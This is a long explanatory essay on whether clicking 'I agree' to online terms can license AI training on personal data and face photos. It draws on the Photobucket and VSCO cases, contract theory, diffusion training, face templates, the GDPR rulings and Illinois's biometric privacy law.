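# Whether click-through consent can license personal data, and face images in particular, for training AI models

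## What clicking "I agree" does, and what training does with a face photo

Click-through consent is the practice of treating a user's click on a button, often labeled "I agree", as acceptance of an online service's terms of service and privacy policy (together, its Terms). Courts have dealt with such clicks for decades, mostly in disputes over subscriptions, refunds and where a customer may sue. Companies that build AI models now also treat the same click, or sometimes mere continued use of a service, as permission to train models on what people have uploaded, including photographs of faces. Whether a click can give that permission depends on what clicking does, legally and morally, and on what training does with the picture.

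Suppose Ruth photographs her friend Tom and stores the picture with a photo service that Tom has never used. When she opened her account, she clicked "I agree" to terms she did not read. The company now wants to use everything it stores to train an image generator, a program that makes new pictures from written descriptions.

Photobucket, the American company that ran the world's leading image-hosting site in the early 2000s, did something close to this. In April 2024 its chief executive told Reuters that he was in talks to license 13 billion photos and videos for training image generators (*Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*). That July its email to users, *Important Updates to Terms of Use, Privacy* (2024), announced a right to license or sell their public pictures to third parties for AI training. Anyone who left pictures in storage after 22 July would count as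 consenting. Users had 45 days to opt out before any sale took effect, but if they did, Photobucket would delete their accounts and all their pictures.

Four people sued, seeking to represent millions of users. They also seek to represent people who appear in the pictures but never had accounts, and who allegedly have no way to opt out, according to Courthouse News's *Photobucket users and subjects sue to stop images from being sold*. Photobucket maintains that it never pursued the plan, according to *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog about internet law. Photobucket has since promised never to train AI on users' photos or videos, in Terms it adopted in August 2026 and which are copied in Too Long Didn't Read's *Terms of Use* (2026).

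### Four kinds of online agreement

Lawyers usually sort online agreements into four kinds, based on what the user sees and does. All four appear in *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc.* (2025), a ruling about a fitness-class subscription by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

In a browsewrap, the user accepts the Terms merely by browsing the site. She isn't asked to agree, and she may never notice the link to the Terms. In a sign-in wrap, the sign-up screen carries a notice that going ahead means accepting the linked Terms, but she can go ahead without opening them. A clickwrap requires her to tick a box or press a button labelled "I agree" or "I accept", with the Terms in a pop-up window or behind a nearby link. A scrollwrap is a clickwrap that displays the Terms on the screen and requires her to scroll to the bottom before she can press the button.

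These agreements can look much alike to the user, but courts usually enforce scrollwraps and clickwraps, rarely enforce browsewraps, and disagree about those in between. On one of ClassPass's screens, the customer typed in her name and pressed "Continue" below a sentence in small grey type: "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use and Privacy Policy." The Ninth Circuit judged the site closest to a sign-in wrap, since the customer could buy a subscription without ever looking at the Terms. None of the buttons she clicked was labelled "I agree", and much of what people loosely call clicking "I agree" is like this.

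Photobucket's email fits none of the four very well. A user who had forgotten her account neither clicked nor browsed. To be counted as agreeing, she only had to leave her pictures where they were. Users who followed the links in the email had to click through the new Terms even if they had come to delete their accounts, as Eric Goldman's blog notes with some distaste.

### One click, three permissions

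Companies rely on a single act of agreement for three different things, which are easy to confuse because they usually appear in the same set of documents.

Clicking "I agree" can form a contract. Contract assent is conduct that a court treats as agreeing to a contract. Under California law, as the Ninth Circuit stated it, the user must have notice of the Terms and must do something that unambiguously shows agreement. Inquiry notice is enough, which means that a reasonable user would have seen that there were Terms, whether or not this user read them. The contract creates obligations between the user and the company, which may include a duty to take any dispute to a private arbitrator.

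The click is also meant to license copyright. Copyright gives its owner control over copying, distributing, displaying and adapting a work, and a licence is the owner's permission to do some of those things. The copyright in a photograph ordinarily belongs to whoever took it, regardless of who is in it. Photo services need some licence because they cannot show a picture on a phone without copying it. Training also involves copying, and a cautious company will want a licence that covers it, whether or not the law requires one.

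Privacy consent is permission that makes a particular use of someone's personal data (information that relates to an identifiable person) lawful or morally acceptable. It ordinarily has to come from the person the data concerns. In 2019 draft guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, the European Data Protection Board distinguished this consent from accepting terms of service. It wrote that contract and consent "are not the same" and warned that people who accept terms might wrongly believe they were giving privacy consent. IAB Europe (2019), a trade association for digital advertising, objected that the Board had not explained how two such similar concepts differed.

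Accepting a contract is different from giving consent under the GDPR. A contract binds both sides, but a person can withdraw her consent at any time. Consent must also be tied to a specific use, while a single contract can cover dozens of subjects. A commentary in the National Law Review describes the European Data Protection Board as treating the two as "entirely different concepts with different requirements and consequences".

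The Terms of VSCO, a photo editing and sharing app, contain all of this in one clause, which PetaPixel's *VSCO Terms of Use Explained* (2026) quotes. "By using our Services", members grant VSCO a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to their content. The licence extends to the "name, image, voice, or likeness" of anyone pictured, and to training AI models on some of the content. VSCO's *Creator Content Standards* narrows this by excluding paying members' content from the training of generative AI. The corresponding rule for free accounts, which The Phoblographer quotes, allows training on whatever their owners post publicly. Eric Wittman, VSCO's chief executive, told PetaPixel that the broad wording is necessary to run the platform and does not let VSCO sell anyone's photos.

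Suppose Ruth posts her picture of Tom publicly on a free VSCO account. Suppose also that the sign-up screen was clear, she clicked the button, and a court would hold her to the Terms. She took the photograph, so she owns the copyright and the licence is valid. VSCO can copy the picture without infringing her rights. But it still has no permission from Tom, because taking the photograph did not give Ruth the authority to consent for him. He made no contract and owns no copyright in the picture, and nobody asked him whether a company could train a model on his face.

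VSCO's general counsel, Sara Lee, described the likeness wording to PetaPixel as a fairly standard licence of the right of publicity, a person's control over how others use her name, face or voice. That explanation works when a member uploads a self-portrait, but Ruth cannot license Tom's right of publicity. Even for a self-portrait, a permission that Ruth can never withdraw could not also count as consent under the GDPR.

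A federal court in Colorado considered similar facts in March 2026, in the Photobucket case. Ms Hughes had uploaded pictures of another plaintiff, Mr Hughes, who had no account. The judge held her to the 2024 Terms because she had not opted out, a conclusion presented as surprising on Eric Goldman's blog. He also held that her agreement did not bind Mr Hughes to the arbitration clause in those Terms. The ruling concerned where the parties must argue their case and did not decide whether anyone had consented to AI training.

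Companies commonly rely on the uploader to vouch for people like Tom. Photobucket's August 2026 biometric policy, reproduced in Too Long Didn't Read's *Biometric Information Privacy Policy* (2026), makes users responsible for "obtaining any necessary permissions or consents" from others in their pictures. Meta's terms for a feature that makes AI images of the user require her to warrant that the photos she supplies show only her.

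Chatbot terms follow the same practice. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the Terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. All six made users liable for what they put in, including for complaints by third parties. All six also let users keep their rights over that material, but five stated that they would train on it unless the user opted out. The sixth was Google, whose training and opt-out wording is in a privacy policy that its Terms did not link to. So a user can keep every right in a picture and still have it used for training by default. The uploader's promise determines who bears the blame if Tom objects, but it cannot replace asking him.

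### What training does with the photograph

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A colour picture 512 pixels square has three brightness values for each pixel, or 786,432 numbers in all. An image generator is a mathematical function whose output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training sets these parameters. Before training, they are more or less random, and the generator produces static.

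In one common method, diffusion, the training program takes Ruth's photograph together with a caption, say "a man laughing at a picnic". It usually compresses the grid of pixels into a smaller grid first. Then it adds a known amount of random noise. The model receives the noisy picture and the caption as input and computes an estimate of the noise. Because the program added the noise itself, it can measure the error exactly:

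L = ‖ε − ε̂‖²

Here ε is the noise that the program added, ε̂ is the model's estimate, and L is the sum of the squared differences between them. The program calculates which way a small change in each parameter would reduce L, and moves each parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this for millions or billions of pictures. Estimating the noise well in effect means predicting the picture underneath it, so the parameters gradually come to reflect how pictures of men, laughter and picnics tend to look. When a user later types in a description, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until a new picture is left.

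Ruth's photograph shifts the parameters by a tiny amount, and a great many other photographs shift the same parameters. Tom's picture is ordinarily not stored anywhere in the finished model, but models sometimes memorise an image closely enough to reproduce it, most often one that occurs many times in the data. After training, the company can delete its copy of the photograph and the model will run exactly as before. So Ruth can end the picture's display by deleting it from her account, but she cannot undo the training that way.

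### Photographs and face templates

A clause about AI may cover more than training an image generator. Wittman gave PetaPixel the example of a system that recommends visually similar pictures. Photobucket's 2024 email went much further, describing third parties "extracting physical features, e.g. measurements" from users' images. The plaintiffs allege that buyers could use the pictures to build facial recognition databases.

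Facial recognition uses a face template, also called a face embedding or faceprint, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers that a program computes from a photograph of a face. Engineers train the program so that pictures of the same person yield lists that are close together and pictures of different people yield lists that are far apart. Fortune (2015) compared the template to a fingerprint in a report on a man who alleged that the photo-book company Shutterfly had added faces to its database without permission. A person couldn't recognize anyone from the list, but a computer could use it to search for someone among millions of pictures.

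A company can hold a photograph without holding a face template. Photobucket stores its users' pictures but says that its face-sorting feature computes templates only on the user's device, after a separate consent pop-up, and that the company never receives them. Meta does compute templates, in the form of embeddings, to check that a user's photos all show the same person, but it commits to deleting them within seconds.

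The diffusion procedure described above does not compute a template of Tom's face to recognise him, although a developer may run face-recognition software on the pictures for another reason. Whether such training still uses biometric data (bodily data that a law protects because it can identify someone) depends on the law. In the policy that Too Long Didn't Read reproduces, Photobucket counts both the photograph and the template as biometric information, and acknowledges that some legal definitions are narrower.

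### Four views

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what Ruth's click permits. Some hold that an adult who accepts Terms that provide for AI training has allowed it, whether or not she read them. Others would count consent only if each person opts in to training separately, after the company has explained what it involves. A third position, which has a basis in European law under the name of legitimate interest, is that a company may train without consent if the interests of the people whose data it uses do not outweigh its own and they have a real chance to object. And some think that no individual's consent, Tom's included, can settle the matter, because a model trained on faces also affects people who did not consent.

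## The case that a click is enough

People who defend click-through consent argue that an adult can agree to a document without reading it, that people do so constantly, and that customers as well as companies would lose out if courts stopped treating this as agreement. They seldom claim that anyone reads the Terms. These arguments come mostly from contract lawyers and mostly predate image generators. To apply them to Ruth's photographs, a defender has to show that her click made a contract, and then that such a contract can include permission to train AI models.

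### What a click signals

Under the objective theory of assent, a court looks at what a person's conduct would reasonably signal to the other side and ignores what she privately thought. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that even if twenty bishops proved that a party had meant something unusual by his words, the law would ordinarily hold him to their usual meaning. Under the accompanying "duty to read", which is really a presumption, courts treat anyone who signs or clicks as having read the document. Ben-Shahar (2008) recounts in *The Myth of the 'Opportunity to Read' in Contract Law* that the rule traditionally covered even people who could not read, because they could have asked someone to explain the document.

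Randy Barnett, a law professor at Georgetown University, defended this position in *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002). He thinks courts enforce a contract because a person has outwardly shown that she intends to be legally bound. Someone who clicks "I agree" shows this, and usually knows she is showing it, even if she has not read a word. Critics of standard forms, Barnett argued, tend to think of a contract as a set of promises, and it is hard to see how anyone could promise things she has never heard of. He compares the person who clicks to a soldier who commits himself to obeying orders he has not yet heard.

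In *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent* (2011), Barnett explained why outward signs of agreement should count. People can respect each other's rights only if they can find out who holds them, and nobody at the photo service can know what Ruth is privately thinking. If an unspoken reservation could undo her agreement, she could hold the company to the contract while it suited her, then cite the reservation to get out of it.

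Barnett's theory has what he calls a "subjective twist". A party may rely on the outward meaning of someone's conduct only if it actually understood the conduct that way. This seems to be a problem for a company that knows its users have not read the training clause. Barnett could answer that the company correctly understands Ruth to be agreeing to terms she has not read. That answer does not settle which terms her agreement covers, and he accepts that courts may scrutinise some form terms more closely than negotiated ones.

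Margaret Jane Radin, another law professor, rejects the whole approach in her book *Boilerplate* (2013). She argues that consent depends on a person's state of mind, so someone who has no idea what she is giving up has not consented to giving it up, and calling her click "consent" degrades the idea. Radin also objects on political grounds that a company with millions of customers can use one form to remove rights that a legislature gave them.

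Defenders reply that a test of inner consent would let companies escape their contracts as easily as customers could. They add that contract law has never required full awareness. Barnes (2026), in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, gives examples from well beyond consumer forms. People who enter a contract knowing they lack some information generally cannot plead mistake afterwards. A contract can also incorporate a separate document that one side has never opened.

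This reply seems largely right about contract law, but it concedes a good deal. Barnes concludes that the real issue is whether particular terms should be enforceable "as a policy matter", and he would leave that to legislation. On his account, Ruth's click proves that she has a contract but gives hardly any reason to think a training clause belongs in that contract. The reply also doesn't address Radin's political objection, which would stand even if every customer had read the form.

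### Llewellyn's blanket assent

The usual way of filling this gap comes from Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most American sales law. In 1960 he proposed that lawyers stop pretending that customers agree to each clause of a form. A customer specifically agrees to the few terms the parties bargained over, such as the price, and to the broad type of transaction. She also gives a "blanket assent" to whatever else the form contains, provided it is "not unreasonable or indecent" and the unread terms leave the reasonable meaning of the bargained terms intact.

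Hillman and Rachlinski (2002) quote this passage in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* and argue that it should govern clickwrap as it governs paper. They acknowledge that people have reasons not to read the terms. The form is long, the customer is in a hurry, and the agent across the counter has no authority to change it. People also settle for partial information once they feel comfortable with a choice, and they have usually decided to buy by the time they see the terms. Hillman and Rachlinski still think courts should presume assent, because businesses generally know better than judges which terms suit a transaction. Courts can then refuse to enforce the exceptions, mainly under the doctrine of unconscionability, which considers how the company obtained agreement to a term and how one-sided the term is.

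Blanket assent has parallels in ordinary purchases. As Ben-Shahar points out, people can agree to buy something without knowing exactly what they will get. A lottery ticket is the extreme case, but someone who buys a watermelon doesn't know how sweet it will be, and nobody thinks the purchase is invalid. He adds that it is usually sensible for customers not to learn the legal terms, because harsh terms help keep prices low and most customers would accept worse terms for a lower price, as they do with an economy-class ticket.

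But Ben-Shahar rejects a common supporting argument, that Ruth's assent counts because she could have read the Terms. He calls the value of this opportunity a myth. For example, eBay's user agreement, which he considers unusually clear, contained a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to the content users supplied, covering copyright, publicity and database rights. He doubted that most people would understand it. Even a user who did would struggle to decide how much less the service should cost in return. VSCO's Terms use much the same wording.

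Journalists, lawyers and others besides the customer can read published terms. PetaPixel read VSCO's licence closely and got VSCO's chief executive to explain it, which few individual photographers could have done. This supports requiring companies to publish their terms, but it does little to show that a particular user agreed to them.

### Terms as part of the product

The most influential judicial defence of click-through consent came from a 1996 case about telephone listings. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold on CD-ROM to the public for about $150 and to businesses for more. Each consumer box carried a notice that a licence was enclosed, and the licence limited the product to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy, ignored the licence and offered the data online for less than ProCD's commercial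 price. A lower court held that he could not have agreed to terms hidden in a box.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, reversed in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that Zeidenberg had accepted, when he bought the software in the shop, that it came with a licence. He compared this to insurance and airline tickets, which people pay for before they receive the detailed terms. The program also displayed the licence on screen and would not run until Zeidenberg indicated acceptance, and he could have returned it for a refund.

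Easterbrook also argued more broadly that terms of use are as much a part of "the product" as the size of the database. A court would not order ProCD to include another hundred directories, so it should not rewrite the licence either. In his view, competition protects customers, because a rival can offer better terms just as it can offer a lower price. If courts improved the terms, sellers would charge more.

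The analogy is weaker for a training clause. ProCD's licence limited what the buyer could do with the company's data, whereas a training clause covers what the company can do with the user's data. The clause is more like a price than a feature, and Easterbrook was suspicious of undisclosed prices. He distinguished Zeidenberg's case from one in which a customer opens the box and finds a demand for an extra $10,000, and noted that such a customer could send the package back. Ruth can close her account if she discovers the clause in time, but she cannot get her data back once the company has trained a model on it.

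### Readers who protect everyone else

Economists argue that sellers will compete over terms even if only a minority of customers compare them. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed this argument in 1979. A seller that uses one form for everybody, and cannot tell readers from non-readers, must write the form to suit the readers or lose them, so the non-readers get the same terms.

A simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose a photo service earns *m* a year from each customer, and a training clause would bring in a further *g* for each customer who stays. Suppose also that a share *r* of customers would read the clause and leave because of it. The clause loses the company money if:

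r × m > (1 − r) × g

If *m* is $10 and *g* is $1, the company does better without the clause if more than about 9 per cent of customers would leave over it. But a free account may earn very little apart from the data. If *m* is also $1, more than half of the customers would have to leave before the clause cost the company money.

Another reason Ben-Shahar doubts the argument is that sellers can find ways to separate customers who read the contract from those who don't. In 2007, his Comcast cable contract introduced an arbitration clause and gave customers 30 days to opt out. The few who read the contract could opt out, and the clause would bind everyone else. Similar opt-outs are now standard among the AI services that Pandit and colleagues examined. A customer who reads the terms can change a setting and keep using the service, so the company has no reason to change the terms for people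 who never read them.

Defenders can say that an opt-out is a good term, since it gives people who care about training what they want without raising the price for people who do not. They can also point out that companies rarely gain much from bad terms. *Just One Click* (2008), an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes a sceptical argument that a firm with power over its customers would usually do better to raise its price. This argument is reasonable for shops but weaker for free services, where taking more data may be the easiest way to get more from users. It is also uncertain whether the minority who read terms is large enough to influence them, and the evidence on reading is not encouraging.

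### How much a person needs to understand

The arguments so far concern contract assent. To show that a click also counts as privacy consent, or makes training morally acceptable, a defender needs an argument about consent in general. Medicine is the obvious comparison, because doctors and researchers have long needed informed consent and have long known that patients misunderstand what they sign. The law review article *Defending Form Contract Consent* draws this comparison and argues that a customer who chooses not to read and clicks anyway has made a reasonable choice that respects her autonomy.

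The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich gave a more careful version in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021). Studies of clinical trials often find that volunteers misunderstood the risks or did not realise that a treatment was experimental. On the standard view, valid consent requires volunteers to understand everything the researchers had to tell them, so many of these volunteers did not validly consent.

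Millum and Bromwich separate what a volunteer must understand from what researchers must disclose. She has to understand that someone is asking her permission, how to give or refuse it, and what the permission is for. Researchers have a duty to disclose because hiding or distorting relevant facts exerts illegitimate control over her decision. If they disclose the facts properly and she fails to take them in, her consent may still be valid. Supporters of the standard view object that a person who has not understood the risks has not really decided to take them.

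Even if Millum and Bromwich are right, their account supports click-through consent less than it first appears to. A patient who skips the leaflet about complications still knows that she is having a knee operation. Ruth knows that she is opening a photo account, but if nothing on the screen mentioned training, she may not know that anyone is asking her permission for it, and then she fails even their modest test. A defender could describe the request more broadly, as permission to use her pictures in accordance with the Terms, which she does understand, but then she would have consented to anything the company chose to write in them.

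Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) argues that the range of actions a person permits depends on certain evidence about how to interpret her behaviour, and not simply on what she had in mind. This helps the defender somewhat, since the Terms are part of the evidence and Ruth knew that they existed. But the company also has evidence that hardly any of its users open them. A sentence beside the button would be far better evidence that her click gave permission to train than a clause behind a link.

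### Services for millions of people

The remaining argument is that a photo service cannot practically negotiate with each of its users. Easterbrook observed that a theatre could make every concertgoer sign a promise not to record the show, but that this would lengthen the queues and raise ticket prices. Scholars have attacked form contracts for generations, in what Hoffman's *Defeating the Empire of Forms* (2023) calls "a faint-hearted campaign", but commerce still depends on them.

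Companies also want to know in advance what will bind their customers. After the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce ClassPass's Terms, NFIB, a small-business association, asked the court to reconsider. In its amicus brief (2025), it complained that the decision left millions of businesses guessing which details of a web page might matter. The dissenting judge thought the decision would drive websites to clickwrap and scrollwrap as the only safe options. Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, found that prospect neither new nor especially alarming.

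These arguments support standard terms, but they do not show that the terms must include any particular permission. It makes sense for users to license the display of their pictures at sign-up, but a service can display pictures without training on them. It could ask about training on one extra screen, without any negotiation, and Photobucket already uses a separate pop-up for its face-sorting feature.

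The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law often guide American courts, has tried to keep the convenience of standard forms while limiting the harm they do. Its Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts, which its members approved in 2022, makes it fairly easy for a company to include standard terms. The consumer has to agree to the transaction after reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable opportunity to review them. In return, courts can later strike out terms that are unconscionable or result from deception. Ben-Shahar was one of the three scholars who drafted the Restatement. It keeps the opportunity to review but relies mainly on later review by courts to protect consumers, as his argument about reading would suggest.

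State attorneys general who opposed an earlier draft thought it made assent too easy to establish. The drafters can answer that stricter rules would produce more clicking and no more understanding. For many terms, it seems reasonable to accept easy assent and rely on courts to strike out what is unfair. If a court strikes out an unfair cancellation fee, the customer keeps her money or gets it back. Training is harder to police afterwards, because by the time a court rules, the photograph has helped to set the model's parameters. Somebody also has to sue, usually over a loss that is difficult to value. Barnes (2024), in *Shifting Towards Boilerplate Regulation*, expects the duty to read to stay as rigid as it is, and would have legislatures prohibit or regulate troublesome terms directly. Legislatures could do that before training begins.

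### Does blanket assent cover training on faces?

Even supporters of click-through consent put some limit on what a click can cover. In *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts*, Ching (2024) describes scholars' views on what people agree to when they accept a form contract, which range from "everything but the radically unexpected" to only what the parties specifically negotiated. Ching himself thinks people consent to pay the market price.

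A training clause has some points in its favor. These clauses are now common, and a person who pays nothing for storage might expect the company to earn money somehow. One photograph makes very little difference to a model, and Ruth keeps her copyright. On Ching's view, one could ask whether free photo storage ordinarily comes with training. The market is currently divided. VSCO's Terms allow training on some pictures, while Photobucket's now rule it out.

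Llewellyn's test also depends on the type of transaction. Ruth opened an account so that the company would keep her pictures and show them to people she chose. Training a tool that sorts those pictures for her fits that purpose reasonably well, but training an image generator for the company's other customers doesn't. Selling the pictures to outsiders who will measure the faces in them, a possibility raised in Photobucket's 2024 email, is even further from what she signed up for.

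The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an older American Law Institute text, has a sharper version of the test. It excludes a standard term if the company has reason to believe the customer would have refused the agreement had she known about the term. Courts have used this rule mainly for insurance policies. Applied to training, the rule would depend partly on what companies know about their users. A company that makes training the default because it expects few people to opt in has at least some reason to think they would object. That inference is uncertain, because people leave most settings alone, and some who dislike training would still accept it to keep a free account.

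I would therefore be reading Llewellyn too generously if I took him to cover every clause that mentions AI, but there is a plausible case that he covers modest ones. His limits seem to exclude a clause that lets a storage company sell pictures for facial measurement. A clause that lets a company train its own image generator on public posts is closer to the limit, and it may become easier to defend simply because more companies adopt it. That is an uncomfortable feature of any test based on expectations. W. David Slawson, whom Hillman and Rachlinski quote, complained in 1971 that standard forms had been unfair for so long that "we no longer even notice the unfairness".

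Whichever clauses pass, none covers Tom, because even in Barnett's theory a contract transfers only the rights of the people who consent to it.

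## The case for separate, informed, opt-in consent

On a stricter view of consent, a company that wants to train on Ruth's photographs must ask her separately from the rest of its Terms, tell her what it plans to do, and go ahead only if she says yes. It would also have to ask Tom, since the face in them is his.

### Why a face might need its own question

People can't replace their faces. Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) opens with findings about finger-scan payments at grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. The legislators observed that people can change a compromised social security number, but someone with a compromised biometric "has no recourse". They added that nobody fully knew the technology's consequences.

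This argument fits face templates much better than image generators. A thief who copies Tom's template could use it to pick him out of other photographs for years. An image generator usually contains no such template, so a thief would have nothing comparable to steal, but Ruth and Tom still cannot reverse the training.

Although Tom's face is hardly a secret, showing it to everyone on the bus does not obviously permit a company to measure it or use it as material for a product. The other passengers will forget him, and he can see roughly who is looking.

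A further reason is that Ruth came for storage, not for training. Llewellyn's test already gives this some weight, but supporters of opt-in consent go further. They think Ruth's permission should depend on what she chose, not on what customers in general put up with, even if most customers would expect a training clause.

The central claim is that permission should cover only what a person knowingly chose. Permission is valuable because it lets people decide what others may do with things that are theirs, and someone who does not know about a request has not decided whether to grant it. This standard need not be very demanding. Ruth doesn't have to understand diffusion or read a privacy policy. Millum and Bromwich's modest test would do, and a single sentence next to an unchecked box could tell her enough to meet it.

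The default matters because some people will miss the question however the company asks it. With opt-in, a person who would have agreed may be left out of the training data, but the company can ask her again next month. That is much easier to correct than training a model on the pictures of someone who would have refused, which can happen with opt-out, because the company can't easily take her out of the model. This seems to me the best argument for opt-in, although it leaves out whatever other people lose if a company ends up with far fewer pictures to train on.

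### Four conditions in European law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) contains the best-known legal version of this view, but consent is only one of its six grounds for using personal data. AI developers often rely on another ground, legitimate interest. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the EU's member governments agreed in October 2026 to seek an amendment that would expressly allow this. The amendment is not yet law.

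When a company relies on consent, Article 4(11) requires that consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action.

Whether consent is *freely given* depends largely on what happens to people who refuse. Under Article 7(4), courts and regulators must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to something the service does not need, but the article does not ban the practice outright. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered how this applies to a dominant social network. According to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), users of a dominant network can still validly consent, but its dominance is an important reason to doubt that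 they did so freely, and the company has to prove that they did.

*Is this the end of consent less tracking by online platforms*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains the ruling's practical effect. Users should be able to refuse a particular use of their data that the contract does not require, without having to leave the network. The company may offer those who refuse an equivalent paid version. On this reasoning, a photo service could perhaps charge users who refuse AI training on their photos, but it would have trouble justifying requiring them to close their accounts.

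Consent is *specific* if it relates to the particular use. When a company asks for it in a document that also covers other matters, Article 7(2) requires the request to be clearly distinguishable from the rest and in plain language. Any part of the document that breaks the regulation does not bind the user. So a European user could be bound by most of a service's Terms without having consented to the training clause.

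For Ruth's consent to be *informed*, she needs to know at least who wants the data and why. The company must also tell her beforehand that she can withdraw. Article 7(3) requires withdrawing to be as easy as agreeing, but withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful. If Ruth consented to training in March and withdrew in June, the company would have to leave her photograph out of any later training run that relied on her consent, but the run it finished in April would remain lawful.

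### The lottery with a ticked box

A dispute about a lottery helped clarify the meaning of *unambiguous*. In September 2013 Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery for German internet users, with two checkboxes on the entry form. Entrants had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them with offers. Planet49 had already ticked the second, which allowed it to track their browsing through cookies stored on their computers. Anyone who objected to the cookies had to untick the box.

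A German appeal court accepted a pre-ticked consent box because users would realise that they could untick it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Planet49* (2019) that consent requires active behaviour. The court pointed out that if someone leaves a tick in place, nobody can tell whether she agreed, or even whether she noticed the box.

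Planet49 also argued that users had consented by pressing the button to enter the lottery. The Court rejected this too, because a company cannot infer consent to one thing from agreement to another. By the same reasoning, pressing "Continue" to open a photo account does not show consent to AI training.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did accept that a user can consent by ticking a box herself. It did not decide whether Planet49 could make the first box a condition of entering the draw, because the German court had not asked. The court also held that users must get enough information to work out easily what their consent will lead to, including how long the cookies last and whether third parties can read them. This requirement rests on a separate EU law about cookies, so it applies to training only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, because a user would presumably want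 to know the same things about her photographs.

A year later the Court considered the same problem in paper contracts. Orange România, a mobile phone company, had customers sign contracts stating that they had consented to the company keeping copies of their identity documents. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-61/19* (2020) that such a clause does not prove consent if the company ticked the consent box before the customer signed. Orange România also made customers who refused put their refusal in writing. The judges objected that the company could not require customers to actively refuse, because it was responsible for obtaining their active consent.

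Article 7(1) puts the burden of proving consent on the company. Terms that declare "you consent to" something are poor evidence of consent, because the company wrote that statement about the user's state of mind.

### Explicit consent for biometric data

European law adds a further condition for some uses of faces. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent for a specified purpose. The regulation does not define "explicit", but ordinary consent already excludes silence, so explicit consent must require something more. The natural reading is that the person must expressly state their agreement, for example by ticking a box beside the words "I agree to the use of my face to train a recognition system".

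Another exception, which a company might try to use for public posts, covers data that the person has "manifestly made public" herself. FRA records that in the Meta case the Court accepted this exception only where the user had explicitly chosen beforehand to make the data available to an unlimited number of people. A self-portrait on Ruth's public account could qualify if she had deliberately chosen that setting, but her choice could not make Tom's picture qualify.

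Article 9 applies only if the company is using biometric data, and a photograph does not automatically count. A developer training an image generator will probably argue that its photographs do not, but that argument is much weaker for a developer training facial recognition.

### Illinois and the written release

BIPA applies before a company collects or otherwise obtains someone's biometric identifier, a term that includes a scan of face geometry. The company must first tell her in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier, for what specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use the data. It must then receive a written release from her or her legally authorised representative, and owning the photograph does not make a friend her representative.

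The company also needs a public policy for destroying the data. It must destroy the data once it has achieved the original purpose for collecting it, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

Under BIPA, a company that holds a person's biometric identifiers may disclose them with her consent, but it may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" them. The Illinois General Assembly wrote no consent exception into the ban on profit, so in that respect BIPA is stricter than the view this section describes.

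Individuals can sue to enforce the law. A person who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if they are greater. She doesn't have to put a dollar value on the harm, which would be difficult. If a company negligently scanned 100,000 people without releases, it could owe them $100 million.

### Could a well-built click now be enough?

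Until 2024, BIPA defined a written release, outside employment, as "informed written consent". According to the law firm Benesch, courts had avoided deciding whether this meant ink on paper. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2979* (2024) settled the matter by adding electronic signatures to the definition. It also limited a person to one recovery of damages if a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from her by the same method. The changes took effect on 2 August 2024.

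The amended law defines an electronic signature as an electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to a record "with the intent to sign". A click can meet that definition. If the company told Ruth on screen that it would compute a template from her self-portraits and use it to train a named recognition system for twelve months, and she then pressed a button marked "I sign this release", she would have given a written release.

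An ordinary sign-up button is much less likely to work, because someone who presses "Continue" intends to open an account and probably does not intend to sign a release about her face. The definition of a release now lists "electronic signature" as an alternative to "informed written consent", so a company might argue that the signature need not be informed. That argument would not help the company much, because the amendment did not change the duty to give written notice first, which is in a different part of the law.

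Plaintiffs are now litigating what the law requires of AI developers, though the cases concern voices rather than faces. In Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators allege that Meta extracted voiceprints from their recordings to train speech models, without giving notice or obtaining releases. They say that complying would have meant identifying each speaker and obtaining a release before using the recording, and that Meta chose "speed and scale" instead. As evidence that Meta knew how to ask for permission, they cite its licensing deals with Judi Dench and other celebrities. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026) reports that the same plaintiffs have brought similar claims against Google.

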